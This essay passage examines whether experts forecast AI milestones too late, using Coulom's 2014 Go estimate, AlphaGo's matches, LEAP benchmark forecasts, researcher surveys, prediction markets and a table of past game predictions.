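The best-known late forecast concerns Rémi Coulom, who introduced Monte Carlo tree search to Go and wrote Crazy Stone. In May 2014 *Wired* published Alan Levinovitz's article about him and that year's computer Go tournament (*Wired Magazine on "The Mystery of Go"*, American Go E-Journal, 2014). According to a copy of the article's opening on dotat.at, Levinovitz wrote that the feat Coulom hoped for might take "another ten years or so". Coulom also estimated about ten years, though he said he didn't like making predictions.

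Ten years from May 2014 is May 2024. The size of the error depends on which of AlphaGo's matches we count:

| Match | Date | Earlier than forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Fan Hui | October 2015 | 8.6 years |
| Lee Sedol | March 2016 | 8.2 years |
| Ke Jie | May 2017 | 7.0 years |

Coulom knew the leading programs as well as anyone. His estimate would have been reasonable if Monte Carlo programs had kept improving as slowly as they did around 2014. It was badly wrong because DeepMind added deep neural networks to Monte Carlo search and put far more people and computers into the work. Knowing a method well may not help much in predicting when someone will greatly improve it.

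Many others apparently agreed with him. In January 2016, Scientific American's *Computer Beats Go Champion for First Time* reported that many had expected a win over a champion to take at least ten more years. David Fotland, author of Many Faces of Go, called the advance "completely unexpected and unprecedented". The magazine's later article, *How the Computer Beat the Go Player*, also describes the win as supposedly at least a decade away. Neither passage names the forecasters or dates their forecasts, so we can't calculate their errors or tell how many people had expected an earlier date. Hiroshi Yamashita did expect one. In 2011 he projected superhuman Go by 2015, which was only about a year too early if we count from the Lee match.

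Forecasts that people make shortly before a surprise are bound to look too late. Suppose someone had predicted every March from 1997 to 2015 that a program would beat a top Go professional ten years later. The first nine forecasts would have been too early, the one from 2006 exactly right, and the last nine too late. The average error would be zero, but a journalist who looked for recent predictions in 2016 would have found only the late ones.

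### Recent evidence of underestimation

Forecasts about AI benchmarks give faster feedback than forecasts about champions. The Forecasting Research Institute runs a monthly survey called LEAP. According to its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the panel includes AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers, economists and people with strong forecasting records.

In one round, the panel predicted the best score any AI system would reach on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* (2026) concluded from newer results that the median expert was "substantially underestimating" progress.

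This is good evidence that experts have recently been too cautious about coding benchmarks, but weaker evidence about games. Designers usually build a new benchmark from problems that current models can't solve, so scores start low and can rise quickly once models learn the necessary skill, as they did on ARC-AGI-3. AI companies also have a much stronger commercial reason to improve their models at programming than at Angry Birds.

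Surveys of AI researchers show a similar change of opinion about general ability. The median date for machines outperforming people at every task moved earlier in all three repeat surveys, from 2061 to 2042 overall. If forecasters already allowed for all the progress they could foresee, later revisions would be about as likely to go in either direction, and all three would move the date earlier about one time in eight. But the first move was only one year, and the groups of researchers changed between surveys. Nobody can measure the forecasts' error until the event happens.

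The 2024 survey may also miss the people who know most about current systems. According to Portfolio, its researchers think it probably underrepresents staff at the leading AI companies, who now publish less at the conferences it samples from. The answers were more than 18 months old when they were published.

Prediction markets avoid that delay because traders can change their positions every day. But they need a result that someone can check, so their contracts tend to be about an official match rather than whether a lab could build a program. The price of the Polymarket contract on Grok and T1 was therefore a poor guide to how well Grok could play.

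Markets could produce a range of dates if they offered contracts with several deadlines. Suppose contracts on a program's first win over a champion cost 10 cents for a win by the end of 2027, 19 cents by the end of 2028 and 40 cents by the end of 2030. Taken as probabilities, those prices give a 9% chance of a first win in 2028, a 21% chance of one in 2029 or 2030, and a 60% chance of one later or never. A single contract, such as the one on Grok, leaves out most of this information.

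### Late forecasts or selective memory

Forecasts about games have missed in both directions. One of the worst was too early. In 1958 the AI pioneers Herbert Simon and Allen Newell predicted that a program would be world chess champion within ten years, unless the rules kept it from competing. The table adds their prediction to the survey results, on the strict reading, and two of the losing bets:

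| Forecast | Expected | Happened | Compared with forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simon and Newell, 1958: world chess champion | by 1968 | 1997 | 29 years later |
| McCarthy, 1968: a win over Levy | by 1978 | 1989 | 11 years later |
| Cook, 1997: a win over Tromp | by end of 2010 | January 2012 | 1 year later |
| Coulom, 2014: a win over a top Go professional | about 2024 | March 2016 | 8 years earlier |
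| 2016 survey: Angry Birds | mid-2019 | no known win | at least 7 years later |
| 2016 survey: poker | start of 2020 | July 2019 | half a year earlier |
| 2016 survey: StarCraft II from video | mid-2022 | no known win | at least 4 years later |
| 2016 survey: all Atari games | early 2025 | March 2020 | 5 years earlier |

More of these milestones came after their forecast dates than before them, but the balance depends on the choice of forecasts, because forecasters in the early decades of AI were mostly optimists and most of those in the two years before AlphaGo expected a long wait.

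Forecasts for the other tasks in the 2016 survey were mixed too. Researchers expected a program to write a good high-school history essay by about the start of 2026, but Zhang and colleagues thought in 2022 that this might already be possible. Researchers also expected a robot to fold laundry as fast as a shop worker by the start of 2022, but no robot could do that by then. Experts may therefore have been too pessimistic about language and too optimistic about robots, which an average across all tasks would hide.

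Selective memory probably explains part of the belief that experts are always too late. AlphaGo's win was front-page news, and journalists went looking for people who had been wrong. When mid-2019 passed and people were still better at Angry Birds, hardly anyone had a reason to look up the forecast. But selective memory can't explain the Forecasting Research Institute's result, because the panel recorded its predictions before the new scores came in.

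A fair test of whether expert forecasts are biased needs a list of milestones written in advance, a fixed standard for each, and a count of only those whose median forecast date has passed. A milestone forecast for 2034 can already have been met early but can't yet be late, so counting every success so far would make experts look too cautious even if their forecasts were unbiased.

The milestone about random new games shows how this could happen. It is due in late 2028 and covers any computer game, including difficult ones. GPT-6 Astra has already learned unfamiliar ARC puzzles in fewer actions than ordinary people needed, and someone could count that as meeting the milestone two years early. But those puzzles are short, and nothing in them moves until the player acts. A fast action game that the model had never seen would be a better test.
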